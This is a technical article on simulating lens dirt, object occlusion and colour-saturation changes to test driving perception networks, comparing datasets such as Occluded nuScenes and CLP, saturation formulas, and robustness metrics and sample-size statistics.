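Some benchmarks for vision-language models use a blurred copy of the image as D instead of black patches. The "lens obstacle" corruption in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) blends the blurred and sharp versions through an elliptical mask with a random shape and position. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, use two, three or four ellipses per image at random positions and angles, with a fixed random seed so that others can reproduce them. The number and size of the ellipses and the strength of the blur control the severity. Each image needs one blur and one blend.

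Blurring ellipses in the image reverses the effect of small specks of dirt. A real speck on the lens is blurred and the scene behind it stays sharp, whereas a blurred ellipse removes the scene's detail and keeps its brightness. Blurred ellipses are more plausible as water drops or condensation, which bend or scatter light but absorb little of it. Calling them "lens occlusion" in general is misleading, because a network that tolerates them may still fail when there is mud on the lens.

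### Semi-transparent dirt masks

A more flexible method draws many spots, each with its own opacity. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a framework for testing software that works out a camera's position while mapping its surroundings, draws dirt as dark, out-of-focus spots. The tester sets their radius, opacity and colour. The four severity levels have 15, 40, 80 and 150 spots, and the framework can combine the spots with simulated rain, as on a real wet road. But the number of spots is a poor measure of severity unless their size stays the same.

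The masks can also come from real dirt. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tao and colleagues sprayed mud onto a transparent film, placed it over a camera lens and photographed a white background. They used software to cut out the mud spots, then pasted them onto images from two driving datasets, nuScenes and Waymo. They varied the size of the spots and moved and rotated the film to get different masks. These masks have the shapes and soft edges of real mud, and one afternoon of spraying could supply enough for very many images. However, the softness depends on the lens opening and the distance to the film, so masks from one camera may not suit another. The white background also fixes how much light the mud appears to scatter.

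#### The construction of Occluded nuScenes

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, altered the images of all six nuScenes cameras in four ways: dirt, water, scratches and haze-like soiling. The dirt simulation works as follows:

1. It divides the image into a grid of 10 by 10 cells. A nuScenes image has 1,600 by 900 pixels, so each cell has 160 by 90.
2. It places dirt patches at random within each cell and makes them stronger where the image is bright, because dirt is more noticeable there.
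3. It builds three layers of patches, M₀, M₁ and M₂, and scales, rotates and positions each at random.
4. It multiplies the sum of the layers by an opacity α, adds the result to the image and cuts off values below 0 or above 255.

I' = clip(I + α·(M₀ + M₁ + M₂), 0, 255)

An α of 0.1 gives light dirt, 0.2 moderate and 0.3 heavy, and the density of the patches also changes. The formula adds the dirt to the image instead of blending it in. Addition shifts light and dark pixels by the same amount, so the contrast between them is unchanged until one reaches 0 or 255, and then it shrinks or disappears, whereas real dirt reduces contrast gradually.

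The water simulation first blurs the whole image in one direction, then blends it with a layer of droplets at an opacity of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Scratches come from a ready-made texture with its own transparency. For the haze, Kumar and colleagues took outlines of soiling from WoodScape, a dataset from wide-angle car cameras. They softened the outlines and blurred the image inside them.

To compare the strength of these changes, they calculated how much each one reduced structural similarity, which measures how closely two images match in local brightness, contrast and structure. It is 1 for identical images.

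| Alteration | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt, drop in similarity | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Water, drop in similarity | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The heaviest water is about as strong as the lightest dirt. The first two water levels are almost the same, possibly because the blur affects the whole image at every level. A tester therefore shouldn't treat "level 2" as a fixed amount of damage or average the results for dirt and water at the same level. Scratches lowered the similarity by 0.34 on average, and haze lowered it by 0.074.

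Kumar and colleagues also cite lower scores from three perception networks as validation. The lower scores confirm that the alterations harm performance, but unrealistic dirt would lower them too. Comparing a network's errors on simulated dirt with its errors on real dirt would be a better check.

The complete set of altered images takes up 310 GB. It keeps the original dataset's annotations, which include objects that the dirt hides completely. This makes sense because a car must avoid a pedestrian even when the pedestrian is hidden from its camera. However, a perfect score may be impossible, so a tester should separately report the network's results on objects that remain partly visible.

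### Generated soiling

Neural networks can also generate the dirt. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to make images and another to distinguish them from real ones, so that the first learns to make more convincing images. Uřičář and colleagues used a version called CycleGAN, which learns to turn clean images into soiled ones without needing clean and soiled images of the same scene. During training, a second generator learns to turn the soiled image back into the original.

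CycleGAN alters the whole image, not just the dirty part, which would spoil a comparison with the clean version. Uřičář and colleagues therefore added a network that locates the generated dirt. They smooth the edges of its mask and enlarge the mask and the generated image fourfold, because CycleGAN worked at a quarter of the original width and height. They then use the general blend, with the smoothed mask as M and the generated soiled image as D. Pixels outside the mask keep their original values.

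Their second method, DirtyGAN, gives more control over the pattern. A network called a variational autoencoder compresses the outline of a real soiling pattern into a short list of numbers, z. Mixing the lists from two patterns,

z = α·z₁ + (1 − α)·z₂

and decoding the result gives a new outline. CycleGAN then changes only the area inside it. Gradually changing α could also animate the mask, for example to imitate water that runs down the lens. The 10,000 images of the Dirty WoodScape dataset come from the simpler pipeline, however, not from DirtyGAN.

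These methods take more work to set up because they need thousands of soiled images, hand-drawn outlines and time on a graphics processor, but each new image then takes little effort. The simpler pipeline is also unsuitable for water, because a drop shows a distorted view of the scene behind it.

Researchers disagree about how realistic the generated dirt is. In a viewing test by Uřičář and colleagues, people without expertise could not tell generated images from real ones, and experts could do so only sometimes. Park, Choi and colleagues, in *CLP*, call the generated dirt unrealistic and say it reproduces blur and scattering poorly. They were presenting a competing dataset, but a result from Uřičář and colleagues gives their criticism some support. A dirt-finding network trained only on generated images scored 47% on real ones, against 74% for one trained on real images, so dirt that looks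 real to people may still differ from real dirt in ways that matter to a network.

### Real dirt and paired recordings

Putting dirt on the glass in front of a working camera avoids most of these problems. The blur and scattering are real, and the ISP receives the dirty image before it sets the exposure and white balance. However, the test is hard to repeat. Jinhyeok (2026), in *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Dust Contamination Simulation Test Apparatus*, says that applying dust by hand leads to inconsistency and human error, and describes a programmable rig that automatically deposits it in a uniformly thick layer. Such a layer is useful for comparing lens-cleaning systems but less representative of a muddy road, where a few thick splashes may leave the rest of the lens almost clean.

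A tester also needs a clean image of the same scene to measure what the dirt changed. Li and Cao (2025), in *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, observe that most methods for restoring obscured images rely on synthetic training data, and that the few earlier datasets pairing real obscured and clean images covered only raindrops.

Park and colleagues built the CLP dataset with a smartphone and a 3D-printed holder that keeps a glass plate 0, 1, 3 or 5 cm in front of the lens. They splashed the glass with wet soil, sprayed it with water or steamed it up, and photographed static scenes. Because the clean and dirty pictures line up, annotators could outline the objects in the clean picture and reuse the labels for the dirty ones. The labels cover 114 classes.

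All eight networks in the main comparison labelled muddy images less accurately with the glass 5 cm from the camera than at 0 cm. This fits the optics, because blur spreads each splash over less of the picture when the glass is farther away, leaving more distinct dark areas. But when Park and colleagues measured image quality directly, the position and extent of the mud often affected it more than distance did.

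CLP is useful for checking a dirt simulation but cannot replace driving data. Many of its scenes are indoors, with walls, tables and laptops, and nothing in them moves. Its size is also unclear. The introduction gives 4,800 degraded images, but the 300 scenes of nine images each described later would make only 2,700 images in total.

Two cameras side by side on a moving car could record pairs of images, one through clean glass and the other through dirty glass, but the views would not match exactly. With the cameras 10 cm apart and a resolution of 32 pixels per degree, an object 10 metres away would shift by about 18 pixels between the images, and one 50 metres away by about 4. Driving the same route twice would avoid the shift, but the traffic and light would differ.

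### Hiding one object behind another

Hard edges are correct for object occlusion. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, M is 1 where the van is and 0 elsewhere.

The cheapest approach is to use occlusion that is already in recorded data. KITTI, a dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe in Germany, labels each object as fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded or unknown. It also records how much of the object lies outside the image. Its detection benchmark combines these labels with the object's size:

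| KITTI difficulty | Minimum box height | Most occlusion allowed | Most of the object outside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | largely occluded | 50% |

A drop in score from the easy set to the hard set doesn't measure the effect of occlusion alone, because the hard set also includes smaller objects and more objects cut off by the image border. A tester should compare objects of similar height and select them by their occlusion labels.

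nuScenes gives the share of an object that is visible across all six cameras, in four bands: 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. An object that a van hides from the front camera may still get a high grade if a side camera sees it. The lowest band is also too broad for a child who runs out from behind a vehicle. If the child is 0.4 metres wide and moves sideways at 2 metres per second, going from hidden to 40% visible takes 0.08 seconds. The annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so they will usually miss this moment.

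Pasting gives finer control. The tester cuts a van out of another image along its outline and places it in front of a pedestrian. If the pedestrian occupies 4,000 pixels and the van covers 2,400 of them, the occlusion is 60%. The van has to be the right size for its distance, stand on the road and match the scene's lighting. Otherwise, the network may react to the odd-looking van rather than to the missing part of the pedestrian. As a control, the tester can paste the same van next to the pedestrian without covering the pedestrian. Any drop in detection there comes from the pasting or the changed surroundings, and the tester can subtract it from the drop measured with the van in front.

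Staged scenes, whether simulated or on a test track, add movement. A simulator stores the position of every object, so it can calculate how much of a pedestrian is visible in each frame by rendering the pedestrian with and without a van that partly blocks the view. On a test track, engineers can move a child-sized dummy out from behind parked cars. This produces real images and timing, but each run takes time and covers only one combination of speeds, positions and light.

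### Keeping the obstruction in the right place over time

Uřičář and colleagues point out that dried mud stays at the same place in the image for the whole drive, while water and foam move. A simulation of mud should therefore use the same mask for every frame from a given camera, varying only the mask's brightness with the light around the car.

Choosing a new random mask for each frame can make the test much too easy for a system that remembers earlier frames. If the mask covers 10% of the image, the chance that it hides a particular point in five frames in a row is 1 in 100,000, but real mud can hide that point for an hour. A car ahead in the same lane stays at almost the same place in the image, so one splash could hide part of it for as long as the camera's car follows it. The changing masks could also make the test too hard for a network that uses motion, because it may respond to the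 flicker itself.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides video for this kind of test. The dataset has ten clean clips, recorded in Michigan with an action camera inside a car, each 128 frames or about 4.3 seconds long. Aher altered each clip in 12 ways, including lens occlusion, at five severity settings from 0.08 to 0.75. This produced 600 altered clips, each aligned pixel by pixel with its clean original. The paper describes the lens occlusion only as partial obstruction by water drops or debris, so users should check in the published scripts that the obstruction stays in the same place from frame to frame.

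DRIVE-C has no bounding boxes or pixel labels, so it can show that a network's output changed but not whether the output was right. Each clip also contains only one type of alteration, whereas rain on a real road often also wets the lens. Aher calculates each clip's sensor-health value from the severity setting, so the value's steady fall as severity rises doesn't show that the clips become harder for a network.

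Unlike mud, a pasted van must change position in the image as the car moves. At 10 metres per second, a van 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves across the view at about 16° per second, while a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, at the same sideways distance, moves at about 7° per second. The hidden part of the pedestrian therefore changes in every frame. If the tester instead keeps 60% of the pedestrian hidden in every frame, the pedestrian never emerges, so the test can't measure how many frames the network needs to detect someone stepping out.

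## Simulating a change in colour saturation

Changing saturation is easier than simulating dirt, because it needs no mask and the same formula applies to every pixel. However, image libraries use two different formulas under the same name, and only one of them keeps brightness roughly constant.

### Two formulas with one name

HSV describes a colour by its hue (its position on the colour circle), its saturation and its value. The value V is the largest of the red, green and blue channels, and saturation is

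S = (max − min) / max

where max and min are the largest and smallest channels. A grey pixel has a saturation of 0. To change saturation in HSV, software multiplies S by a factor k, caps the result at 1 and converts the pixel back. Hue and value stay the same, so below the cap each channel c becomes

c' = k·c + (1 − k)·V

The other method blends the pixel with its luma Y, a weighted sum of the channels that approximates how bright the pixel looks:

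Y = 0.299·R + 0.587·G + 0.114·B

c' = k·c + (1 − k)·Y

PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* uses the luma blend. Kornia, another image library, offers both methods and describes the factor identically for both: 0 gives a black-and-white image, 1 the original, and 2 twice the saturation. A test report that gives only "saturation factor 0.5" therefore doesn't show which method was used.

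Suppose a pixel on a red jacket is (200, 60, 40), which has a saturation of 0.8 and a luma of about 100.

| Operation | Result | Red minus green | Luma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (200, 60, 40) | 140 | 100 |
| Halve S in HSV | (200, 130, 120) | 70 | 150 |
| Blend halfway with grey | (150, 80, 70) | 70 | 100 |

Both methods halve the colour difference, but the HSV method also makes the jacket much brighter, so a test that uses it measures the network's response to brightness as well as saturation.

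The extra brightness varies with the colour. Halving S raises the luma of a yellow marking at (200, 200, 40) by only 9 and that of a blue sign at (20, 60, 200) by 68, but doesn't change that of grey asphalt. This also changes the contrast between colours. On a stop sign with a red background of (200, 30, 30) and letters of (200, 200, 200), the letters are 119 luma steps brighter than the background. Cutting S to a tenth in HSV shrinks the gap to 12, and the word almost disappears. The luma blend keeps the gap at 119 for any factor below 1. If a network misses the sign in the HSV version, the tester can't tell whether the cause was the weaker red or the fainter lettering.

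Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the saturation noise in their colour test small to avoid distorting the structure of the images. Anyone who must use the HSV method, for example to compare results with earlier work, can add a control that raises the brightness without weakening the colour. For the jacket, adding 50 to each channel gives (250, 110, 90), which has the same luma as the HSV result and the same colour differences as the original. If the network does as badly on the control as on the HSV image, the cause is more likely to be the change in brightness than the change in saturation.

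### When HSV scaling resembles haze

The halved HSV pixel is an equal mixture of the original and a light grey of (200, 200, 200). Daytime fog can produce the same mixture. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard fog equation:

I = R·t + L·(1 − t)

R is the clear scene, L is the light the fog scatters towards the camera, and t is the transmission, the share of the scene's light that gets through. With t = 0.5 and L = (200, 200, 200), the jacket becomes (200, 130, 120), the same colour as in HSV.

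The match holds for this jacket because its brightest channel happens to equal the brightness of the fog. Fog mixes every pixel with the same light, whereas HSV scaling mixes each pixel with a grey as bright as that pixel's own largest channel. HSV scaling would therefore leave a black tyre at (30, 30, 30) and grey asphalt at (120, 120, 120) unchanged. The same fog would lighten the tyre to (115, 115, 115) and the asphalt to (160, 160, 160), halving the contrast between them.

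Fog also depends on distance. In even fog, transmission falls with the distance ℓ as

t = exp(−β·ℓ)

where a larger β means thicker fog. Sakaridis and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is about 3/β. They simulated visibilities of 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. At 300 metres, half the light gets through from an object 69 metres away, 90% from one at 10 metres and 14% from one at 200 metres. HSV scaling fades all three objects equally.

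HSV scaling therefore imitates haze fairly well in a small part of a daytime image where everything is about equally far away and about as bright as the haze, such as a close crop of a distant sign. It imitates haze poorly across a whole street. It is even less accurate at night, because the standard equation assumes the scattered light is the same everywhere, and lamps make it uneven.

The fog equation, like the dirt formulas, applies to amounts of light rather than stored pixel values, so the saturation factor doesn't equal the transmission even where the match looks exact. With a gamma of 2.2, fog that lets through half the light would change the jacket's colour to about (200, 151, 148), which is paler than the HSV result. Halving S in the stored image corresponds more closely to a transmission of two-thirds.

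A tester who wants fog should use the fog equation, which needs a distance for every pixel. These distances are hard to get from recorded images. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated them from pairs of images in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, but the estimates had large holes and errors, which they repaired by fitting flat surfaces to small regions of similar colour. They also found that fog looked wrong on sunny scenes, where sharp shadows remained. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images had both an overcast sky and a usable estimate of the fog's colour. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the distance problem by adding fog to computer-generated streets, for which the exact distances are known. The result looks far more realistic, according to the paper, but the streets are artificial.

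### The ImageNet-C "saturate" corruption

ImageNet-C is a widely used set of ordinary photographs with corruptions at five severity levels. Its code includes a corruption called "saturate", but the software library TorchUncertainty lists saturation among the corruptions that the original ImageNet-C paper did not use. Another library, YAMLE, contains an adapted copy of the code. For images larger than 64 pixels, "saturate" multiplies S by one constant, adds another and caps the result at 1. The last two columns below apply these constants to the red jacket and to a dull, stone-coloured wall.

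| Level | Multiply S by | Then add | Jacket (200, 60, 40) | Wall (120, 110, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | (200, 158, 152) | (120, 117, 114) |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | (200, 186, 184) | (120, 119, 118) |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | (200, 25, 0) | (120, 100, 80) |
| 4 | 5 | 0.1 | (200, 25, 0) | (120, 64, 8) |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2 | (200, 25, 0) | (120, 60, 0) |

Levels 1 and 2 reduce colour saturation, while levels 3 to 5 increase it. From least to most colourful, the order is level 2, level 1, the original image, then levels 3, 4 and 5. On a plot of score against level, the images would therefore change from nearly grey at level 2 to strongly coloured at level 3.

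An average over the levels can hide opposite weaknesses. Suppose one network loses 15 points at each of levels 1 and 2 and none at the others, while another loses 10 points at each of levels 3 to 5 and none at the others. Both lose 6 points on average, but the first has trouble with faded colours and the second with exaggerated ones. The levels also aren't equal steps, even within one direction. The jacket reaches full saturation at level 3 and doesn't change after that, but the wall keeps changing up to level 5.

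The added constants also give colour to objects that had none. An exactly grey pixel has no hue, so software usually assigns it a hue of 0, which is red. Level 5 then turns a grey of (150, 150, 150) into a dull pink, (150, 120, 120). With slight noise, a road pixel might be (150, 149, 151), which still looks grey, but level 5 turns it into a clear purple, (116, 81, 151). Street scenes contain a lot of asphalt and concrete, so level 5 largely tests how a network handles coloured noise.

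The constants also depend on image size. For images of 32 pixels or less, level 5 multiplies S by 2.5 instead of 20. The test would therefore be much milder for a classifier that receives small crops of traffic lights than for a detector that receives the whole frame, even though the name and level number are the same. It is safer to report the factors and give separate results for colour loss and colour gain.

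### Clipping at high saturation

At high factors, both methods lose information in different ways. The HSV method caps S at 1, which preserves the hue but makes different colours identical. Doubling S turns both the jacket pixel (200, 60, 40) and a paler fold of the same jacket at (200, 95, 80) into (200, 25, 0), so the edge between them disappears, and halving the saturation afterwards would not restore it.

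The luma blend can push channels below 0 or above 255, where PyTorch and Kornia clip them, and this can change the hue. An orange road marking at (230, 100, 40) has a luma of 132. Tripling its saturation would give (426, 36, −144), which clips to (255, 36, 0) and moves the hue from 19° to 8°, where 0° is pure red. Clipping also changes the luma, so the blend no longer preserves brightness. Tripling the saturation in HSV would instead give (230, 73, 0), which is still orange.

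Beyond a certain saturation factor, the test measures the effect of clipping more than that of stronger colour. Testers can find this point by counting how many pixels first reach a limit at each factor. If the count is high in lamps, signs and lane markings, they should report the results for those features separately, even if the count is low for the whole image.

### Hue and white-balance shifts

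Changing the saturation makes a red lamp paler or stronger but normally leaves it red, whereas a hue shift can turn it amber, which changes its meaning. In PyTorch, a hue shift is a separate operation that rotates every colour around the colour wheel without changing its HSV saturation or value.

An error in the white-balance gains tints grey objects and can make some colours stronger while it weakens others. The effects on a grey road and the red jacket differ as follows:

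| Change | Grey road (120, 120, 120) | Jacket (200, 60, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Halve S in HSV | unchanged | (200, 130, 120) |
| Blend halfway with grey | unchanged | (150, 80, 70) |
| Rotate hue by 36° | unchanged | (200, 156, 40) |
| Gains of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 | (144, 120, 96) | (240, 60, 32) |

If a grey road surface looks orange in a recording, the cause is more likely lighting or white balance than the saturation setting, and a test that varies only saturation will miss the problem. Mixing libraries is also risky, because a hue factor of 0.1 means 36° in PyTorch but 0.1 radians, or about 6°, in Kornia.

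### Re-running raw data through a changed processor

Both saturation formulas alter a finished picture. In a real camera, the image signal processor (ISP) usually changes saturation earlier, and later steps act on the changed colours. A tester with raw sensor data can reproduce this by running the data through a software ISP with different settings.

Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, built such an ISP. After colour correction, it sharpens the image, reduces noise and applies a brightness curve. To halve saturation at the colour-correction step, a tester can write the luma blend as a matrix:

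R' = 0.65·R + 0.29·G + 0.06·B

G' = 0.15·R + 0.79·G + 0.06·B

B' = 0.15·R + 0.29·G + 0.56·B

The result depends on where in the processing chain the saturation is changed. If the change comes before a brightness curve with a gamma of 2.2, the jacket ends up at about (167, 98, 93). The same blend on the finished picture gives (150, 80, 70). Sharpening and noise reduction may widen the difference, because they act on the altered colours if the change comes before them and on the original colours if it comes after.

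Oala and colleagues compared changing the ISP with corrupting the finished picture, using microscope images of blood cells and drone images of cars. They made 12 versions of the ISP, trained a network on the output of each, and tested every network on all 12. They also tested the networks on ImageNet-C-style corruptions at level 3, leaving out those that an ISP could not cause, such as snow.

| Task | Same ISP as in training | Changed ISP | Corrupted finished picture |
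|---|---|---|---|
| Cell classification, accuracy | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Car labelling, intersection over union | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Different networks also did best in the two kinds of test. For blood cells, none of the three best networks under changed ISPs was among the three best under corruptions. For cars, only one network was in both groups. A team that chose its network by the corruption test could therefore have picked the wrong one for a new ISP.

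This doesn't show that ordinary saturation tests exaggerate the harm. The 12 versions differed in how they filled in colours, sharpened and reduced noise, but white balance and colour correction stayed the same. The corruptions may also have been stronger, and Oala and colleagues acknowledge that an exact comparison is impossible. The changed rankings are a better argument for testing through the ISP, but someone would have to repeat the experiment using driving images and varying the saturation settings.

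Testers can also search a software ISP for settings that increase a network's errors while keeping the pictures close to the originals, as Oala and colleagues did. For the blood-cell images, the size of the visible change predicted the loss of accuracy poorly. At one search strength, changing the blur altered the pictures almost twice as much as changing the black level but reduced accuracy by about a third less. Testers could use the same search to look for harmful colour-correction settings within the range that a manufacturer uses.

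The main obstacle is that the method needs raw data, and many driving datasets contain only finished pictures. Molloy and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to reverse the ISP and recover approximate raw data, but the result lacked information found in real raw data. Re-running the ISP also can't imitate a different lens or colour filter, because the effects of the original ones are already in the recording. A practical compromise is to record a few hundred raw frames, process them at several saturation settings, and find the luma-blend factor that best matches each setting. If the remaining differences between the blended and reprocessed frames barely affect the network's output, the tester can use the simple blend on the full dataset.

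### Choosing a range from real footage

In *PerturbationDrive*, three assessors increased each alteration until a person could no longer tell from the image how to drive, set the maximum just below that point, and divided the range into five equal steps. This keeps the images interpretable but doesn't show which saturation levels a car will encounter. A person can drive from a black-and-white picture in most situations, so the method may allow far more colour loss than a working camera produces.

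Real footage gives a better range if the tester follows the same coloured objects across conditions, such as stop signs, painted lane markings and a colour chart in front of the car. The average saturation of whole frames is misleading, because a road through a forest has more colour than one through a concrete underpass, whatever the camera does. HSV saturation is also unreliable in dark areas, where a nearly black pixel of (8, 4, 4) has an S of 0.5. The footage should come from the production camera and ISP software, and cover dawn, midday, rain, tunnels and street lighting.

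The saturation measurement has to match the formula used to change saturation. For HSV scaling, the factor is the object's S in each recording divided by its S in a reference recording. For the luma blend, the factor is the same ratio with (max − min) / Y in place of S. Using one formula's measurement with the other gives the wrong range of factors. For example, if S for the jacket falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the HSV factor is 0.5, but a luma blend with that factor lowers S only to 0.53. Reaching 0.4 takes a luma-blend factor of about 0.33.

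If, for example, 98% of the measured luma-blend factors lie between 0.4 and 1.3, the tester could use 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for colour loss and 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for colour gain. Adding one value below 0.4 and one above 1.3 would show how quickly performance falls outside the normal range. By comparison, level 5 of "saturate" multiplies S by 20, while the open-source ISP that Molloy and colleagues used has a maximum saturation factor of 4.

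Recordings made in fog need to be handled separately, because they would widen the saturation range to cover a condition that a saturation test alone does not reproduce. The calculation should also exclude clipped lamps, because their recorded colour depends on exposure and no longer shows how the ISP handled saturation.

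## Scoring the damage and deciding how much is acceptable

A tester can score a network on clean and altered versions of the same images. Testers commonly express the difference between the two scores in several ways, which can rank the same networks in opposite order.

### Drop, retained performance and corruption error

Let S be the score on the clean images and S' the score on the altered ones, both from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The common measures are:

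- absolute drop = S − S'
- retained performance = S' / S
- corruption error = (1 − S') / (1 − S'ᵦ)

Here S'ᵦ is the score of a chosen baseline model on the same altered images. A corruption error below 100% means the network did better than the baseline. In the following invented example, the baseline scores 0.35 on the altered images.

| Network | Clean score | Altered score | Absolute drop | Retained | Corruption error |
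|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 70% | 89% |
| B | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 80% | 98% |

B looks more robust by absolute drop and retained performance, while A looks more robust by corruption error. A car with mud on its lens would be better off with A, which still scores higher. B loses less partly because it started with a lower score. Absolute drop and retained performance can also rank networks differently. A network that fell from 0.20 to 0.12 would have a smaller drop than either A or B but would retain only 60% of its original score.

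*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for bird's-eye-view networks, uses the last two measures and calls retained performance the resilience rate. It alters the nuScenes validation images in eight ways, each at three severity levels: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, fewer colour levels, failed cameras and lost frames. The score combines average precision with errors in an object's position, size, orientation, speed and attributes. For each corruption, the resilience rate is the mean score over the three levels divided by the clean score. To calculate the corruption error, *RoboBEV* subtracts the score at each level from 1, adds up the results and divides by the same sum for a baseline network, DETR3D. Both measures are then averaged over the eight corruptions.

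None of the eight corruptions covers part of a lens or scales colour saturation, so the results can't replace a test of either, but they do show that real networks swap ranks. The table uses figures from the extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which covers 33 models. The last column is the clean score multiplied by the resilience rate.

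| Network | Clean score | Resilience rate | Corruption error | Mean altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 70.8% | 100.0% | 0.299 |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 55.0% | 100.0% | 0.299 |
| BEVFormer-S (small) | 0.262 | 76.9% | 114.4% | 0.202 |

BEVFormer-S has the highest resilience rate among the camera-only detectors, yet it scores far below Sparse4D and DETR3D on altered images. Sparse4D loses almost half its score on those images and ends up level with DETR3D. A test report should therefore give both the clean and altered scores, so that readers can calculate any of the measures. Corruption error needs particular care, because if the baseline performs badly on mud, every other network looks good by comparison.

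### What an average hides

Scores should be plotted against severity because an average can conceal important differences between networks. Suppose patches cover 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the image. One network scores 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, while another scores 0.55, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.10. Both average 0.35, but the second is the better choice if the car can tell when dirt covers more than 20% of the view and stop relying on the camera. The horizontal axis should be a physical quantity, such as the share of the image covered or the saturation factor.

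The range of severities on the curve matters too. Xie and colleagues chose levels that avoided very large losses because they feared such losses would make the conclusions unreliable. That is reasonable for ranking networks, but a tester who wants to know where a network collapses has to test higher severities.

An average over conditions can be just as misleading. The smaller version of BEVerse, another network in the benchmark, has a mean resilience rate of 49%, but it retains 68% of its score when cameras fail and only 13% in the dark.

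It is also useful to split the results by distance. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a lidar detector on KITTI. By their criteria, 34% of the cars it reported within about 35 metres were wrong, compared with 76% of those farther away. *PEM* (2023), on modelling perception errors for simulators, also lists an object's size and occlusion among the factors that affect the errors. Stopping distance is a sensible basis for the distance bands. With half a second of delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 62 metres from 100 km/h. A network that first misses a pedestrian at 80 metres has time to correct the error, but at 15 metres it may not.

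An overall miss rate can hide poor detection of pedestrians when most of the test set is cars. For example, a network that misses 2% of 950 cars and 40% of 50 pedestrians misses only 3.9% of all road users.

For occlusion, the report should also show where the patch was. A tester can move the same patch over a grid of, say, 24 positions and map the drop in score at each. If the score drops by 30 points at two positions and doesn't change at the other 22, the average drop is 2.5 points. But dried mud stays in place, so if it covers one of those two positions, the network's score is 30 points lower for the whole drive.

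### Whether a completely hidden object counts as a miss

When mud on the lens completely hides a pedestrian, an estimate of risk should count that pedestrian as a miss. Such cases don't help in comparing networks, though, because no network could find the pedestrian from a single frame.

Suppose a test has 1,000 pedestrians and a patch of dirt completely hides 60 of them. The network misses those 60 and 40 others, which is 10% of all pedestrians and 4.3% of the 940 who are at least partly visible. The second figure is misleading on its own because it can improve as the patch grows. A larger patch may completely hide pedestrians the network was already missing, which removes them from the calculation.

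A driver couldn't see a child hidden behind a parked van either, so counting a miss would penalise the network for a problem that only a lower speed or another viewpoint could solve. A better measure is the delay from when a set share of the child, such as 10%, becomes visible to when the network first detects the child.

Testers who leave hidden objects out of the score should mark them as "ignore" instead of deleting their labels. A network that uses earlier frames may correctly report a pedestrian behind the mud, and without a label the scoring software would record a false alarm. KITTI has a similar category, "DontCare", for regions that nobody annotated. Patel and Jung excluded detections in those regions because the detections were not necessarily wrong.

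### Counting scenes instead of frames

The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 annotated frames, but they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. A network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss the same pedestrian half a second later, so the second miss adds little information. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent frames is

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

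where n is the total number of frames, m the number per scene and ρ the correlation between results within a scene. With 40 frames per scene and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 6,019 frames are worth about 294 independent ones.

Resampling avoids having to estimate the correlation. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew 150 scenes at random from the 150, with repeats allowed, and kept every evaluated frame of each drawn scene. They recalculated the scores, repeated this 2,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. To compare two methods, they used the same draws for both and calculated the interval for the difference. A tester can compare scores on clean and altered images in the same way.

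The choice of unit can change the conclusion. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of video prediction outside driving, resampling whole videos instead of single trials made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide. Patel and Jung ran 240 checks of whether a limit on wrong detections held after a change of distance, weather or dataset. They got a definite answer in 168 of them when they counted frames, but in only five when they counted whole recordings. Even scenes may not be fully independent, because several can come from one drive with the same car and weather. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a study of driving metrics, therefore also resamples whole driving logs.

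### What three successes prove

Closed-loop and test-track experiments often have only a few runs. Suppose a car stops for a dummy behind a muddy lens in three runs out of three. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of three successes is (1 − p)³. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³ = 0.05

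p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

So the car could fail in up to 63% of such runs. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower, but three runs can't show that. For n runs without a failure, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Solving for n gives the number of runs that a tester needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
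| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

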